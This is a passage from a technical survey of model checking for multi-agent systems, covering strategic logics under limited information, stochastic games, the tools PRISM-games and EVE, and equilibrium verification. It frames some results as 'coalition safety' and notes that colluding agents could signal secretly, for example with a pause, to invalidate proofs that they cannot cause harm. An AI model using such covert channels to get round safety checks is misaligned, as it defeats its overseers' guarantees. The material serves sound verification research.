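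With full information, *a* and *b* can win after every deal. If each knows only its own card, they cannot guarantee a win. When *a* holds the queen, it must swap to get the ace if *b* holds the king, but if *b* holds the ace, *a* must keep the queen and *b* must change the rules. Since *a* sees only its queen, it cannot tell these two deals apart. They can win all other deals without communication if *a* keeps an ace and swaps a king, and *b* changes the rules exactly when it holds the ace. A single bit sent from *b* to *a* would therefore let them win after every deal.

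For coalition safety, the choice of semantics therefore determines what a proof of inability covers. The full-information reading treats the coalition as a single agent that sees the whole state, so this agent can choose any actions that the members could choose by sharing information. A proof that the coalition lacks an ability therefore also covers secret channels among its members, as long as using a channel does not otherwise change the game. The limited-information reading lets each member act only on its own observations, so a proof of inability assumes that the model includes every channel between them. In the card game, *b* could invalidate such a proof by signalling to *a* with a brief pause before it moves, if *a* can notice the pause.

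The full-information reading produces false alarms. It counts a gang of robbers as able to open the safe even if none of them can learn the code. In *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010) propose an intermediate reading, in which a "virtual supervisor" receives everything the coalition's members observe and tells each of them what to do. Under this reading the two robots can win, but the robbers still cannot be sure of opening the safe. Model checking is decidable even with perfect recall, because the coalition acts on a single combined set of observations.

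The pooled reading seems the best default for agents suspected of colluding, because a proof of inability then covers any exchange of observations among the members, though not information from an outsider. Nested formulas need care because the reading assumes that the virtual supervisor passes on only instructions, so members keep none of the pooled knowledge when the coalition ends. A real agent might remember what it learned in one coalition and use it in the next.

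Sometimes leaking information is itself harmful. Tabatabaei and Jamroga add an operator to ATL for an agent's uncertainty, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the number of cases the agent considers possible. In the card game, *a* starts with one bit of uncertainty about *b*'s card. In their own example, a voter must be able to vote on two proposals while leaving a coercer with two bits of uncertainty about the votes. Requiring only that the coercer never learns either vote is weaker, because the coercer might still learn that the two votes were the same.

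### Bounded memory and short strategies

Real agents have finite memory, so undecidability for unlimited memory need not rule out verifying them. In *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, Schobbens (2004) described a version of ATL in which each agent has a given memory as a realistic compromise with reasonable complexity. Checking agents with bounded recall can also help answer questions about perfect recall. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone do this with a third truth value, "undefined". A result of true or false also holds under perfect recall, while "undefined" leaves the question open.

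Natural strategies limit the length of the strategy's description. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. In the approval game, the supervisor can use this list:

1. If *armed*, freeze.
2. Otherwise, do nothing.

The usual measure of a strategy's complexity is the total number of symbols in its conditions. Here it is 2, one for *armed* and one for the condition "true", which "otherwise" stands for. The logic NatATL adds a bound to the coalition operator, so that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤k φ means C can guarantee φ with natural strategies of total complexity at most k. The formula ⟨⟨*s*⟩⟩≤2 G ¬*executed* is true in the approval game but false with a bound of 1, because the supervisor could then only take the same action in every state.

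Conditions can also describe the past with regular expressions over the history. Malvone lists NatATL as Δ₂ᵖ-complete without these history-based conditions and PSPACE-complete with them, whether information is full or limited. For games with chance, *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) finds that model checking with deterministic natural strategies is NP-complete.

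Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024) built their first tool for NatATL, described in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, as part of VITAMIN, an open-source model checker. The tool generates strategies in order of increasing complexity, deletes the transitions each one rules out, and checks the remaining model with standard methods. It therefore finds a simplest winning strategy if one exists within the complexity bound. For strategies that depend on the past, it unrolls the game into a tree of limited height, so the check covers only histories up to that length.

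Short strategies suit human supervisors, who have to understand and follow them, but are a poor model of a trained attacker. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) points out that every natural strategy corresponds to an ordinary one, but some ordinary strategies have no natural equivalent. A proof that no strategy of complexity 10 leads to harm does not rule out harm from a neural network with millions of parameters.

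### Bounded memory when probabilities are uncertain

A model's transition probabilities often come from data and may be slightly wrong. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (AAMAS 2026), Berthon, Katoen and colleagues study whether a coalition with limited information and bounded memory still has an ability when these probabilities shift. They use a probabilistic version of ATL in which ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥0.5 φ means that coalition C can make φ true with probability at least 0.5.

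In one example, two companies share a river, and each can treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its water, the quality becomes high or low with probability 0.5 each. One company alone can therefore guarantee a probability of 0.5 that the river is clean in the next step. But if every probability may be off by 0.05, this guarantee fails because the true probability could be 0.45. The two companies together can still guarantee a probability of at least 0.95.

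An agent's memory in this framework is a finite automaton, which is strictly more powerful than remembering the last *k* observations. Suppose an agent sees blue or red, waits for an unknown time, and must then repeat the colour. An agent with two memory states can do this, but one that remembers only the last *k* observations fails whenever the wait is too long.

The complexity depends on how the probabilities may vary:

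| Uncertainty | Coalition's strategies | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| each probability off by at most ε | deterministic | Σ₂ᵖ |
| a fixed number of unknown parameters | deterministic | Σ₂ᵖ |
| any number of unknown parameters | randomised | third level of the hierarchy over the real numbers |

Σ₂ᵖ, described in the discussion of ATL's complexity, is the class of questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all replies, some condition holds?" The last row involves questions with three alternating quantifiers over real numbers, which are much harder. With unbounded memory, the problem is undecidable even without uncertainty about the probabilities.

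These are theoretical upper bounds. Berthon and colleagues leave lower bounds open and present no tool. Their formal definition requires only that the formula be true for each possible set of probabilities. Read literally, this lets the coalition use a different strategy for each set, which is the two-door problem again. A deployed agent that does not know the true probabilities needs one strategy that works for every possible set.

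### Language models as strategy proposers

Checking NatATL is slow mainly because of the search, since the number of possible rule lists grows exponentially with the bound k. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, June 2026) replaces this search with a language model. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, receives a description of the game, the coalition, its goal and the bound, and proposes rules for each member. VITAMIN then checks the rules. If they fail but ordinary ATL shows that some strategy exists, the model receives an explanation and tries once more.

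The dataset contains 4,211 games with formulas. Five experts selected the scenarios and built the first games by hand. The team then generated variants by renaming agents and actions, changing the formulas or altering the games.

The system reached 92% accuracy on 1,411 of these cases. VITAMIN rejected the model's strategy in 41 cases, and in 72 the model produced no valid strategy although ordinary ATL did not rule one out. The result excludes another 51 cases whose output was cut off at the token limit, and counting them as failures would lower accuracy to about 89%. Both figures include cases where the model correctly proposed no strategy, so neither measures how often it finds a strategy when one exists.

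The system handled a game with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and a bound of 100 in about 200 seconds. NatSTV, an existing tool, timed out at 14 states with a coalition of three and a bound of 10. This comparison overstates the new system's advantage, because an exhaustive search that finds nothing proves that no strategy exists within the bound, while a language model that finds nothing may have overlooked a strategy or run out of tokens to write it down. A stronger language model would presumably find more strategies, but its failure to find one still wouldn't prove that none exists.

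Only the ATL check, a conventional algorithm, can prove that a coalition lacks a winning strategy within the bound. It does this by showing that the coalition has no winning strategy of any length, which rules out a short one. In the 72 cases where the model failed and the ATL check did not rule out a strategy, it remains unknown whether one exists within the bound.

Finding a defence can sometimes prove that a coalition cannot force harm. If the model proposes a strategy for the remaining agents that prevents the harm, and the checker accepts it, the coalition cannot force the harm. The proof holds even if the coalition's members communicate secretly, because the defence has to work against everything the coalition might do. However, the defenders' rules must use only facts that the defenders can observe. NatATL's basic version does not enforce this, because it lets every agent's conditions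 refer to any proposition in the model.

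## Model checking of stochastic games

ATL can express only whether a coalition can guarantee an outcome, and in matching pennies neither player can guarantee a win. If players can randomise, we can instead measure how likely a coalition can make an outcome, whatever the others do. This probability is called the value of the game.

### The value of a game

Suppose a runner is trying to leave a building with two exits. In each round, the runner picks an exit and, at the same time, a guard guesses which one. If the guess is wrong, the runner escapes. If it is right, the guard captures the runner with probability ½, and otherwise they play another round.

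This game is zero-sum, because the runner wants to maximise the probability of escape and the guard wants to minimise the same number. For a runner's strategy σ and a guard's strategy τ, let P(σ, τ) be the probability that the runner ever escapes. The value is

v = sup_σ inf_τ P(σ, τ)

Here "inf" gives the runner's worst case over the guard's strategies, and "sup" gives the best such worst case over the runner's strategies. The guard may know the runner's strategy but can't predict its coin tosses.

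Who has to commit to a strategy first matters in ATL but does not affect a stochastic game's value, because swapping "sup" and "inf" gives the same number, a property called determinacy. In the example of the supervisor who can watch only one of two channels, the value is ½. Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and Gillette and Everett extended the theory to endless play in 1957 (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026, *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*).

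The runner has to randomise. If it follows a deterministic strategy, however complicated, a guard who knows the strategy guesses right every time. The runner then survives *n* rounds with probability (½)ⁿ and never escapes. A biased coin is better than none. If the runner goes left with probability p ≥ ½ in each round, the guard's best reply is always to guess left, and the probability of escape *w* satisfies

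w = (1 − p) + p · w/2, so w = (1 − p)/(1 − p/2)

This is 0 for p = 1, about 0.18 for p = 0.9, about 0.57 for p = 0.6 and ⅔ for p = ½. A model checker restricted to deterministic strategies would therefore report that the runner cannot secure any chance of escape, although the runner can secure a ⅔ chance.

### Solving the game one state at a time

To calculate the value directly, let v be the probability of escape at the start of a round if both sides play optimally. The table gives the probability of escape after each pair of choices:

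| | Guard guesses left | Guard guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Runner goes left | v/2 | 1 |
| Runner goes right | 1 | v/2 |

A one-round zero-sum game like this is a matrix game, and linear programming solves it. If the runner goes left with probability x and right with probability y, the program is to maximise u subject to

x · v/2 + y ≥ u
x + y · v/2 ≥ u
x + y = 1, with x and y at least 0

The first line covers a guess of left and the second a guess of right, so u is what the runner gets against the worse of the two guesses. The solution is x = y = ½, which gives u = ½ + v/4. Since u is also the value at the start of the round, v = ½ + v/4, so v = ⅔.

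In a larger game, the value of each state depends on the values of many others, so the usual method is value iteration. It assigns 1 to the target states and 0 to all others. It then repeatedly replaces each non-target state's number with the value of the matrix game built from the current numbers. For the runner this gives 0, 0.5, 0.625, 0.656, and each update divides the distance to ⅔ by four. After *k* updates, the number equals the highest probability of escaping within *k* rounds that the runner can guarantee. The linear programs also return x and y, so the method produces a strategy as well as a value.

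### The logic rPATL

The logic rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards) combines ATL's coalitions with probabilities and expected totals. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, illustrate it with two robots crossing a grid. In slightly simplified notation, one of their formulas is

⟨⟨*robot₁*⟩⟩ P_max=? [¬*crash* U^≤10 *goal₁*]

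It stands for the highest probability with which robot 1 can ensure that it reaches its goal within 10 steps and without crashing, however robot 2 moves. Another formula concerns an expected total:

⟨⟨*robot₂*⟩⟩ R^crashes_≤1.5 [F *goal₂*]

A reward is any number added up along a path, so it can also measure something undesirable. Here, each crash adds 1. The formula means that robot 2 can keep the expected number of crashes before it reaches its goal to at most 1.5, whatever robot 1 does. A path that never reaches the goal counts as having an infinite total, so robot 2 cannot satisfy the formula by standing still.

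In the robot study, each robot starts in one corner and heads for the corner where the other started, and obstacles deflect a move with probability 0.25. Without a time limit, robot 1 can guarantee a safe arrival with probability 0.912 on a 5×5 grid, 0.939 on a 10×10 grid and 0.958 on a 20×20 grid. These figures hold even if robot 2 only tries to ram it. That assumption is pessimistic because robot 2 has its own destination. The 2020 version of rPATL also has formulas for equilibria.

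To check a formula about coalition C, the algorithm turns the game into one with two players. The first player chooses a joint action for C, and the second chooses a joint action for everyone else. In the state *armed* of the approval game, with C = {*a*, *b*}, each player has four joint actions, so the matrix has 16 entries. With ten agents on each side and two actions per agent, it would have more than a million.

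Merging agents in this way also lets them share random numbers. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, point out that two players who act on a shared coin toss can behave in ways they could not with separate coins. Suppose two runners have one round to escape, and succeed only if both choose the same exit and the guard guesses the other. With a shared coin they succeed with probability ½, but with separate coins they can guarantee no more than ¼.

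The two-player game gives a value of ½. This is the safer upper bound on harm, but it overestimates what agents can achieve together without a shared coin.

### PRISM-games

The main tool for rPATL is PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, whose version 4.11 appeared in October 2026. Chen, Forejt and colleagues presented the original tool in *PRISM-games* in 2013. It handled only games in which agents take turns, and PRISM-games 3.0 added simultaneous moves. According to PRISM's website, the tool also supports turn-based games with real-time clocks.

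A model consists of modules, each with variables that take finitely many values. Commands say how the variables change, and each command has a label for the actions, a condition and a probabilistic update. For the runner game, one command could look like this:

`[left, guess_left] place=inside -> 0.5:(place'=inside) + 0.5:(place'=caught)`

If the runner is inside and goes left, and the other player guesses left, the runner either stays inside or is caught, each with probability 0.5. The label lists two actions so that the result can depend on both players' choices. Separate declarations assign modules to players and define rewards.

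Letting players move simultaneously instead of in turn can considerably change what they can guarantee. In one of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' case studies, two investors trade in a futures market that can bar them from investing, and their profits fall if both cash in during the same month. Over three months, an investor who takes turns with a hostile rival can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 by investing immediately. If they choose simultaneously, the investor can guarantee about 4.33 by investing in the first month with probability about 0.49 and otherwise waiting, because the rival can no longer be sure of investing in the same month.

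In another case study, a user buys from three service providers that share information about who has paid. In the turn-based model, the user deals with one provider at a time, so the others learn of a missed payment before the next request. In the concurrent model, the user can send requests to all three at once and obtain more services without paying, so verifying only the turn-based model would underestimate what a dishonest user can gain.

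For a property with a step limit, such as U^≤10, PRISM-games works backwards from the last step and solves one matrix game per state and step. The method itself is exact, and the strategy it produces may depend on how many steps remain. For a property without a step limit, the tool first uses graph algorithms to find the states whose value is exactly 0 or 1, then approximates the values of the other states by value iteration. The strategy it produces in this case depends only on the current state.

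The tool runs value iteration twice to compute expected totals. A robot that stands still forever adds no crashes, so an iteration that starts from 0 would give this behaviour a total of 0, although the logic defines the total as infinite. The first run replaces every zero reward with a small positive number, so that waiting increases the total. The second run uses the real rewards and starts from the results of the first.

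For concurrent games, PRISM-games uses an explicit engine, which stores every reachable state and transition in memory as sparse matrices. ATL\*AS, by contrast, compresses sets of states into logical functions. PRISM-games constructs the matrix games only during the calculation and passes them to a linear programming library.

### ALOHA and the limits of size

The largest model in Kwiatkowska and colleagues' evaluation describes ALOHA, a protocol for sharing a communication channel. Three users each want to send a packet. A packet sent alone in a time slot gets through with a fixed probability, and the probability is lower if several users send at once. After a failure, a user raises its backoff counter and waits for a random number of slots between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1, where *k* is the counter's value.

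The zero-sum check treats users 2 and 3 as a coalition and user 1 as their opponent. It computes the lowest expected time in which the coalition can guarantee that both its packets get through, even if user 1 sends only to get in the way. The table shows the cost of this check as the maximum value of the backoff counter rises:

| Maximum counter | States | Transitions | Updates in the two runs | Time for the two runs |
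|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,111 | 10,100 | 58 + 47 | 2.1 seconds |
| 3 | 22,812 | 56,693 | 71 + 57 | 6.0 seconds |
| 4 | 107,799 | 355,734 | 109 + 86 | 33.7 seconds |
| 5 | 556,168 | 2,401,113 | 193 + 150 | 5.3 minutes |
| 6 | 3,334,681 | 17,834,254 | 362 + 279 | 64 minutes |

Building the largest model took another two minutes, and the graph algorithms took about five. Raising the counter by one multiplies the number of states by four to six and also increases the number of updates. At the last step, the running time grows twelvefold.

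Three million states sounds like a lot, but ALOHA is an easy case. The coalition has 1.01 actions to choose from in an average state and user 1 has 1.00, presumably because the users are mostly waiting. Nearly all the matrix games therefore have a single entry. Other models from the same evaluation give agents more choice:

| Model | States | Average actions per side | Time for value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
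| ALOHA, counter up to 6 | 3,334,681 | 1.01 and 1.00 | 64 minutes |
| Futures market, 48 months | 1,972,773 | 1.74 and 1.29 | 46 minutes |
| Service providers, largest version | 714,849 | 2.60 and 1.96 | 113 minutes |
| Robots on a 24×24 grid | 330,626 | 2.84 and 2.84 | 12 minutes |

The service-provider model has about a fifth as many states as ALOHA and needed 30 updates instead of 641, yet it took nearly twice as long. This suggests that updating one state took more than a hundred times as long as in ALOHA. In some states of the service-provider model, one side has 16 actions and the other has eight. Trained agents tend to have a real choice at every step. For models where agents have a choice in almost every state, Kwiatkowska and colleagues put the limit for a two-hour run at hundreds of thousands of states. They measured this in 2020 with 16 GB of memory, so newer machines should do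 better.

### When to stop iterating

Value iteration usually approaches the true value without reaching it, so PRISM-games stops when the largest relative change between two updates falls below a threshold. Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that this rule does not bound the error.

A small change to the runner game shows why. Suppose that thick fog keeps both players where they are with probability 0.999 in each round, and that otherwise the round goes as before. The fog only delays the outcome, so the value is still ⅔. But each update now adds very little:

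vₙ₊₁ = 0.0005 + 0.99925 · vₙ

A rule that stops once the relative change is below 0.1% would stop after about 750 updates and return roughly 0.29, less than half the true value. A stricter threshold would help in this game, but with any fixed threshold, the rule would still stop too early if the fog were thick enough.

How much this matters depends on what one wants to prove. Because the iteration starts from 0, every value it produces is a valid lower bound, apart from rounding errors. If the runner is a rescue robot, 0.29 is a correct but weak guarantee that it can get out. But 0.29 is a serious underestimate of the danger if the runner is an attacker, so proving coalition safety requires an upper bound.

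The obvious remedy is to run a second iteration that starts from 1 and approaches the value from above. In the original runner game, the upper bounds are 1, 0.75, 0.6875 and 0.672. After three updates the lower bound is 0.656, so the value must lie between 0.656 and 0.672. The algorithm can stop when the two bounds are close enough. In the version with fog, it would need about 6,100 updates to bring the bounds within 0.01 of each other, but it would not stop too early.

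However, the upper bound can get stuck if the players can keep the game going forever. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, give the example of a player who hides and wants to get home dry, while an opponent holds a single snowball. The table shows the first player's probability of success, with v as the value of another round:

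| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player runs | 0 | ⅓ + v/3 |
| Player hides | 1 | v |

A player who runs while the opponent waits gets home, stays in place, or slips and gets wet, with probability ⅓ each. The true value is ½. But if the current upper bound is 1, hiding appears to be worth 1 whatever the opponent does, because the player seems able to hide now and win later. The next bound is therefore also 1, even though a player who keeps hiding may never win.

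The solution is to lower the bound to what the player can get by leaving. Against a player who nearly always hides, the opponent does best to wait, so the relevant exit is to run while the opponent waits. With a current bound of 1, this is worth ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔. Repeating the step gives 5/9, then 14/27, and the bound approaches ½. Grobelna and colleagues generalise this to any set of states in which the players could together keep the game forever, and prove that the two bounds always converge to the same value.

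Two earlier attempts had failed. A method from 2009 sometimes returned upper bounds below the true value. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019), by Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar, proposed another, but its bounds can fail to meet in games where endless play is possible. Grobelna and colleagues left an efficient implementation in PRISM-games to future work. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (January 2026), which allows for uncertain transition probabilities, still used the relative change between updates to test for convergence.

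The snowball game also shows that a value need not be attainable. If the player cannot slip, running while the opponent waits always succeeds, and the value rises to 1. The player can get home dry with probability at least 1 − ε by running with a small probability ε in each round. But no strategy achieves exactly 1, because the player has to run at some point and the opponent might throw in that round. The formula ⟨⟨*player*⟩⟩P≥1[F *home*] is therefore false, although an algorithm that compares the value with the threshold will return "true". This discrepancy arises only when the threshold equals the value.

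In larger games, near-optimal strategies can require probabilities that are doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. Even 2^(−2¹¹) is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic. Such strategies are too long to write out, which for years prevented researchers from showing that approximate values have short proofs. In November 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee proved that if the value is clearly above or below a threshold, there is a proof of polynomial length that can be checked in polynomial time. Finding the proof may still be hard, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known even for games in which the players take turns.

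Until tools include sound stopping rules for concurrent games, a practical way to obtain an upper bound is to fix the opponents' strategy. Value iteration can produce such a strategy, here for the guard. Fixing it turns the game into a Markov decision process for the runner, for which there are reliable methods of bounding the error. The runner's maximum in this process is an upper bound on the value of the game, because a better strategy for the guard could only lower it. If the guard tosses a fair coin, for example, the runner's maximum is exactly ⅔. The bound is looser if the guard's strategy is poor, but it still holds. Relying on the bound in a deployed system, however, requires ensuring that the guard plays this strategy.

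## Equilibrium verification

A zero-sum analysis assumes that every agent outside the coalition wants it to fail, which is often too pessimistic. For example, when two robots cross a 5×5 grid and robot 2 is hostile, robot 1 can guarantee a safe crossing with a probability of only 0.912. But a crash would also stop robot 2 from reaching its own corner. In *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018) found that on grids of 4×4 or larger, without a time limit, the robots have equilibrium strategies with which both arrive with probability 1, because they can take the time to avoid each other. In a later case study of two aircraft with neural collision-avoidance systems, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that equilibrium strategies can bring the aircraft to a safe distance sooner, which a zero-sum analysis misses.

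Assuming that the other agents are hostile can also hide danger. In the approval game, *a* and *b* cannot force execution because *s* could freeze the system, but the command may still be executed if *s* wants that too.

Rational verification assumes that agents are self-interested rather than hostile. It gives each agent its own goal and examines what happens if the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, argue that a violation matters little if it could occur only through irrational choices. They regard Nash equilibrium as a natural starting point, but not the only sensible notion of rationality.

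### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Suppose again that each agent has a temporal formula as its goal. If strategies are deterministic, a choice σ of one strategy for each agent produces a single path π(σ). Let NE be the set of all σ that are Nash equilibria. For a property φ, rational verification asks one of two questions:

- **E-Nash:** does π(σ) satisfy φ for some σ in NE?
- **A-Nash:** does π(σ) satisfy φ for every σ in NE?

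E-Nash may be enough for someone who installs all the strategies, because they need only one good equilibrium and no agent has a reason to leave it. A user who cannot choose the strategies needs A-Nash, for example with φ = G ¬*harm*. One algorithm can answer both questions, since A-Nash fails for φ exactly when E-Nash holds for ¬φ.

Gutierrez and colleagues illustrate E-Nash with two robots that must swap corners on a 4×4 grid with obstacles and have to move at every step. The problem is to determine whether there is an equilibrium in which both robots arrive and never collide. In one layout, no such equilibrium exists. Only one robot has a place to wait, by moving back and forth between two cells, while the other passes. In a second layout, both robots have such a place, and a safe equilibrium exists.

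If a game has no equilibrium, A-Nash is vacuously true for every property. For example, matching pennies with deterministic strategies has no equilibrium, because whoever loses could have won by showing the other side. A-Nash is therefore true for both X *match* and X ¬*match*. One should always check first that an equilibrium exists, by solving E-Nash with φ = *true*.

*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) proposes a stronger definition for games without an equilibrium. The property must hold whenever the agents are as close to equilibrium as the game allows, meaning the most any of them could gain by deviating is as small as possible.

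### How EVE searches for an equilibrium

Gutierrez and colleagues' tool EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment) addresses both questions. An agent that achieves its goal has no reason to deviate, so EVE only needs to check the agents that don't achieve theirs. A path can therefore result from an equilibrium if and only if, whenever one of these agents deviates, the others can still prevent it from achieving its goal.

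The algorithm has four steps:

1. Translate each agent's goal into a parity automaton and run all the automata alongside the game. A state now records the state of the game and of every automaton. The agents' actions stay the same, and so do the equilibria.
2. For each agent *j*, find the punishment region Punⱼ. This is the set of states from which all the other agents together can prevent *j* from achieving its goal, whatever *j* does. It is the solution of a two-player parity game, like the games that ATL\*AS solves.
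3. Pick a set W of winners. For each loser *j*, delete all states outside Punⱼ. Also delete every joint action from which *j* could leave Punⱼ by changing only its own action.
4. Search the rest for a path on which every agent in W achieves its goal. For E-Nash, the path must also satisfy φ. If there is no such path, try another W.

A path that this search finds yields an equilibrium in which all agents follow the path and, if an agent *j* deviates, the others punish *j* forever.

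In the approval game, let *a*, *b* and *c* want the command executed and let *s* want it never executed. The automata add no information here, because the game state already records whether execution has happened. Agent *s* can prevent execution from every state except *executed*. The punishment region of *s* is therefore {*executed*}, and the punishment region of each of *a*, *b* and *c* is {*idle*, *armed*, *frozen*}.

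No equilibrium leads to execution. If one did, *s* would be the loser, and the whole path would have to stay inside {*executed*}. This is impossible because the game starts in *idle*.

If *s* wins, the path has to stay inside {*idle*, *armed*, *frozen*}. The algorithm also deletes some joint actions in *armed*. For example, if only *a* approves and *s* does not freeze, the system stays in *armed*, but *b* could also have approved and achieved its goal. The path on which everyone waits in *idle* forever remains, because a single approval changes nothing. So the game has equilibria, and none of them leads to execution.

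Punishment works only if the other agents notice a deviation and know who is responsible. Strategies in EVE can depend on all past actions, whereas two older tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, base strategies on states alone. Gutierrez and colleagues ran all three tools on increasingly large versions of a three-player game. EVE found an equilibrium in every version, PRALINE found none, and MCMAS found none in the versions it finished. What agents can observe therefore affects which equilibria exist, as well as what coalitions can force.

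The threats that sustain a Nash equilibrium need not be credible. A warehouse robot could threaten to block an aisle forever if another robot enters it, although this would stop its own deliveries. If the threat keeps the other robot away, the first robot never has to carry it out, and the two strategies can form a Nash equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history, which rules out such threats. Brice and colleagues consider it the better notion of rationality for games that unfold over time.

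### Benchmarks and complexity

One of EVE's tests is a gossip protocol, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. At any time, a server either answers clients or exchanges updates with other servers. Its goal is to keep returning to the exchange of updates. EVE confirmed that no equilibrium has all servers exchanging updates forever (E-Nash) and that in every equilibrium, at least one server keeps returning to its clients (A-Nash). The table gives the running times on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory:

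| Servers | States | Transitions | Existence of an equilibrium | E-Nash | A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.4 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 2.3 seconds | 36 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 17 seconds | 10.6 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 3.4 minutes | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 78 minutes | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

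PRALINE and MCMAS took more than two hours on E-Nash and A-Nash with only five servers. EVE did better on a voting protocol with fewer transitions, where it solved A-Nash for eight players in about 12 minutes. These models are still tiny compared with the models with millions of states that PRISM-games can handle in zero-sum checks.

Building the game with the automata, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the goals, takes most of the running time. The number of possible sets of winners also doubles with each additional agent, but the running time is only polynomial in the number of states of the original game.

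Simpler goals help a lot. Gutierrez and colleagues study a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), whose formulas say that if certain things keep happening, then certain other things keep happening. The conditional guarantee about seller 2's prices, G F *high₂* → G F *high*, has this form. They also study mean-payoff goals, where each agent maximises its average payoff per round in the long run. Their results for E-Nash are as follows:

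| Agents' goals | Property φ | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| any temporal formula | any temporal formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | any temporal formula | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial for a fixed number of agents |
| mean payoff | any temporal formula | PSPACE-complete |
| mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

The pricing game requires quantitative goals such as mean payoffs, so the drop in complexity from doubly exponential time to NP makes questions about markets easier to answer.

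All these results assume that agents see the whole state and do not randomise. With limited information and more than two agents, even whether an equilibrium exists is undecidable. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, considers stochastic games in which agents randomise and maximise their expected payoffs. It is also undecidable whether such a game has an equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges, even if the agents receive payoffs only when the game ends. The problem becomes NP-complete if all the agents are extremely averse to risk.

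### Nash and correlated equilibria in PRISM-games

PRISM-games handles chance and numerical payoffs by solving a narrower problem. It looks for one subgame-perfect equilibrium that is best by a chosen criterion and reports its value. As in the zero-sum case, the tool repeatedly works through the states and solves a one-round game in each, but here every coalition has its own payoff.

The user can choose between two types of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a joint action from a known distribution and sends each agent its own part. No agent can gain by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light is an everyday example of such a device.

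Let p(*a*, *x*) be the probability that the device recommends action *a* to agent *i* and the joint action *x* to the others. Agent *i* has no reason to switch from *a* to another action *b* if

Σₓ p(*a*, *x*) · [uᵢ(*a*, *x*) − uᵢ(*b*, *x*)] ≥ 0

where uᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if this holds for every agent and every pair of actions. These conditions are linear in p, so linear programming can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. A Nash equilibrium also requires p to be a product of separate probabilities, one for each agent, and this makes the problem nonlinear for three or more agents.

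Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, compared the time needed to find Nash and correlated equilibria in randomly generated one-round games. In one class of games with three players and four actions each, finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff took about ten minutes for Nash equilibria and 0.08 seconds for correlated equilibria.

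The same paper introduced fairness as a second criterion for choosing among equilibria. The welfare-best equilibrium maximises social welfare, which is the sum of all payoffs. The fairest equilibrium minimises the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs.

### Three cars at an intersection

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compare these options on three cars that meet at an intersection. The path of car 2 crosses the paths of cars 1 and 3, which do not cross each other. Each car either goes or yields:

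| Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes | goes | goes | −1000, −1000, −100 |
| goes | goes | yields | −1000, −100, −5 |
| goes | yields | goes | 5, −5, 5 |
| goes | yields | yields | 5, −5, −5 |
| yields | goes | goes | −5, −1000, −100 |
| yields | goes | yields | −5, 5, −5 |
| yields | yields | goes | −5, −5, 5 |
| yields | yields | yields | −10, −10, −10 |

In the welfare-best equilibrium, car 2 yields and cars 1 and 3 go, giving payoffs of (5, −5, 5). Going would lower car 2's payoff from −5 to −1000, and yielding would lower car 1's or car 3's from 5 to −5. A correlated signal cannot raise the total payoff above 5, so the welfare-best Nash and correlated equilibria are the same.

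In another equilibrium, only car 2 goes, and the payoffs are (−5, 5, −5). The fairest correlated equilibrium uses a fair coin to choose between these two, so each car gets 0 on average. The cars obey because they can infer from the signal what the others will do. For example, if car 2 is signaled to yield, cars 1 and 3 are about to go. The sum in the condition above is then ½ · (−5 + 1000) = 497.5, which is positive. The total payoff under this equal split is 5 points lower than in the welfare-best equilibrium.

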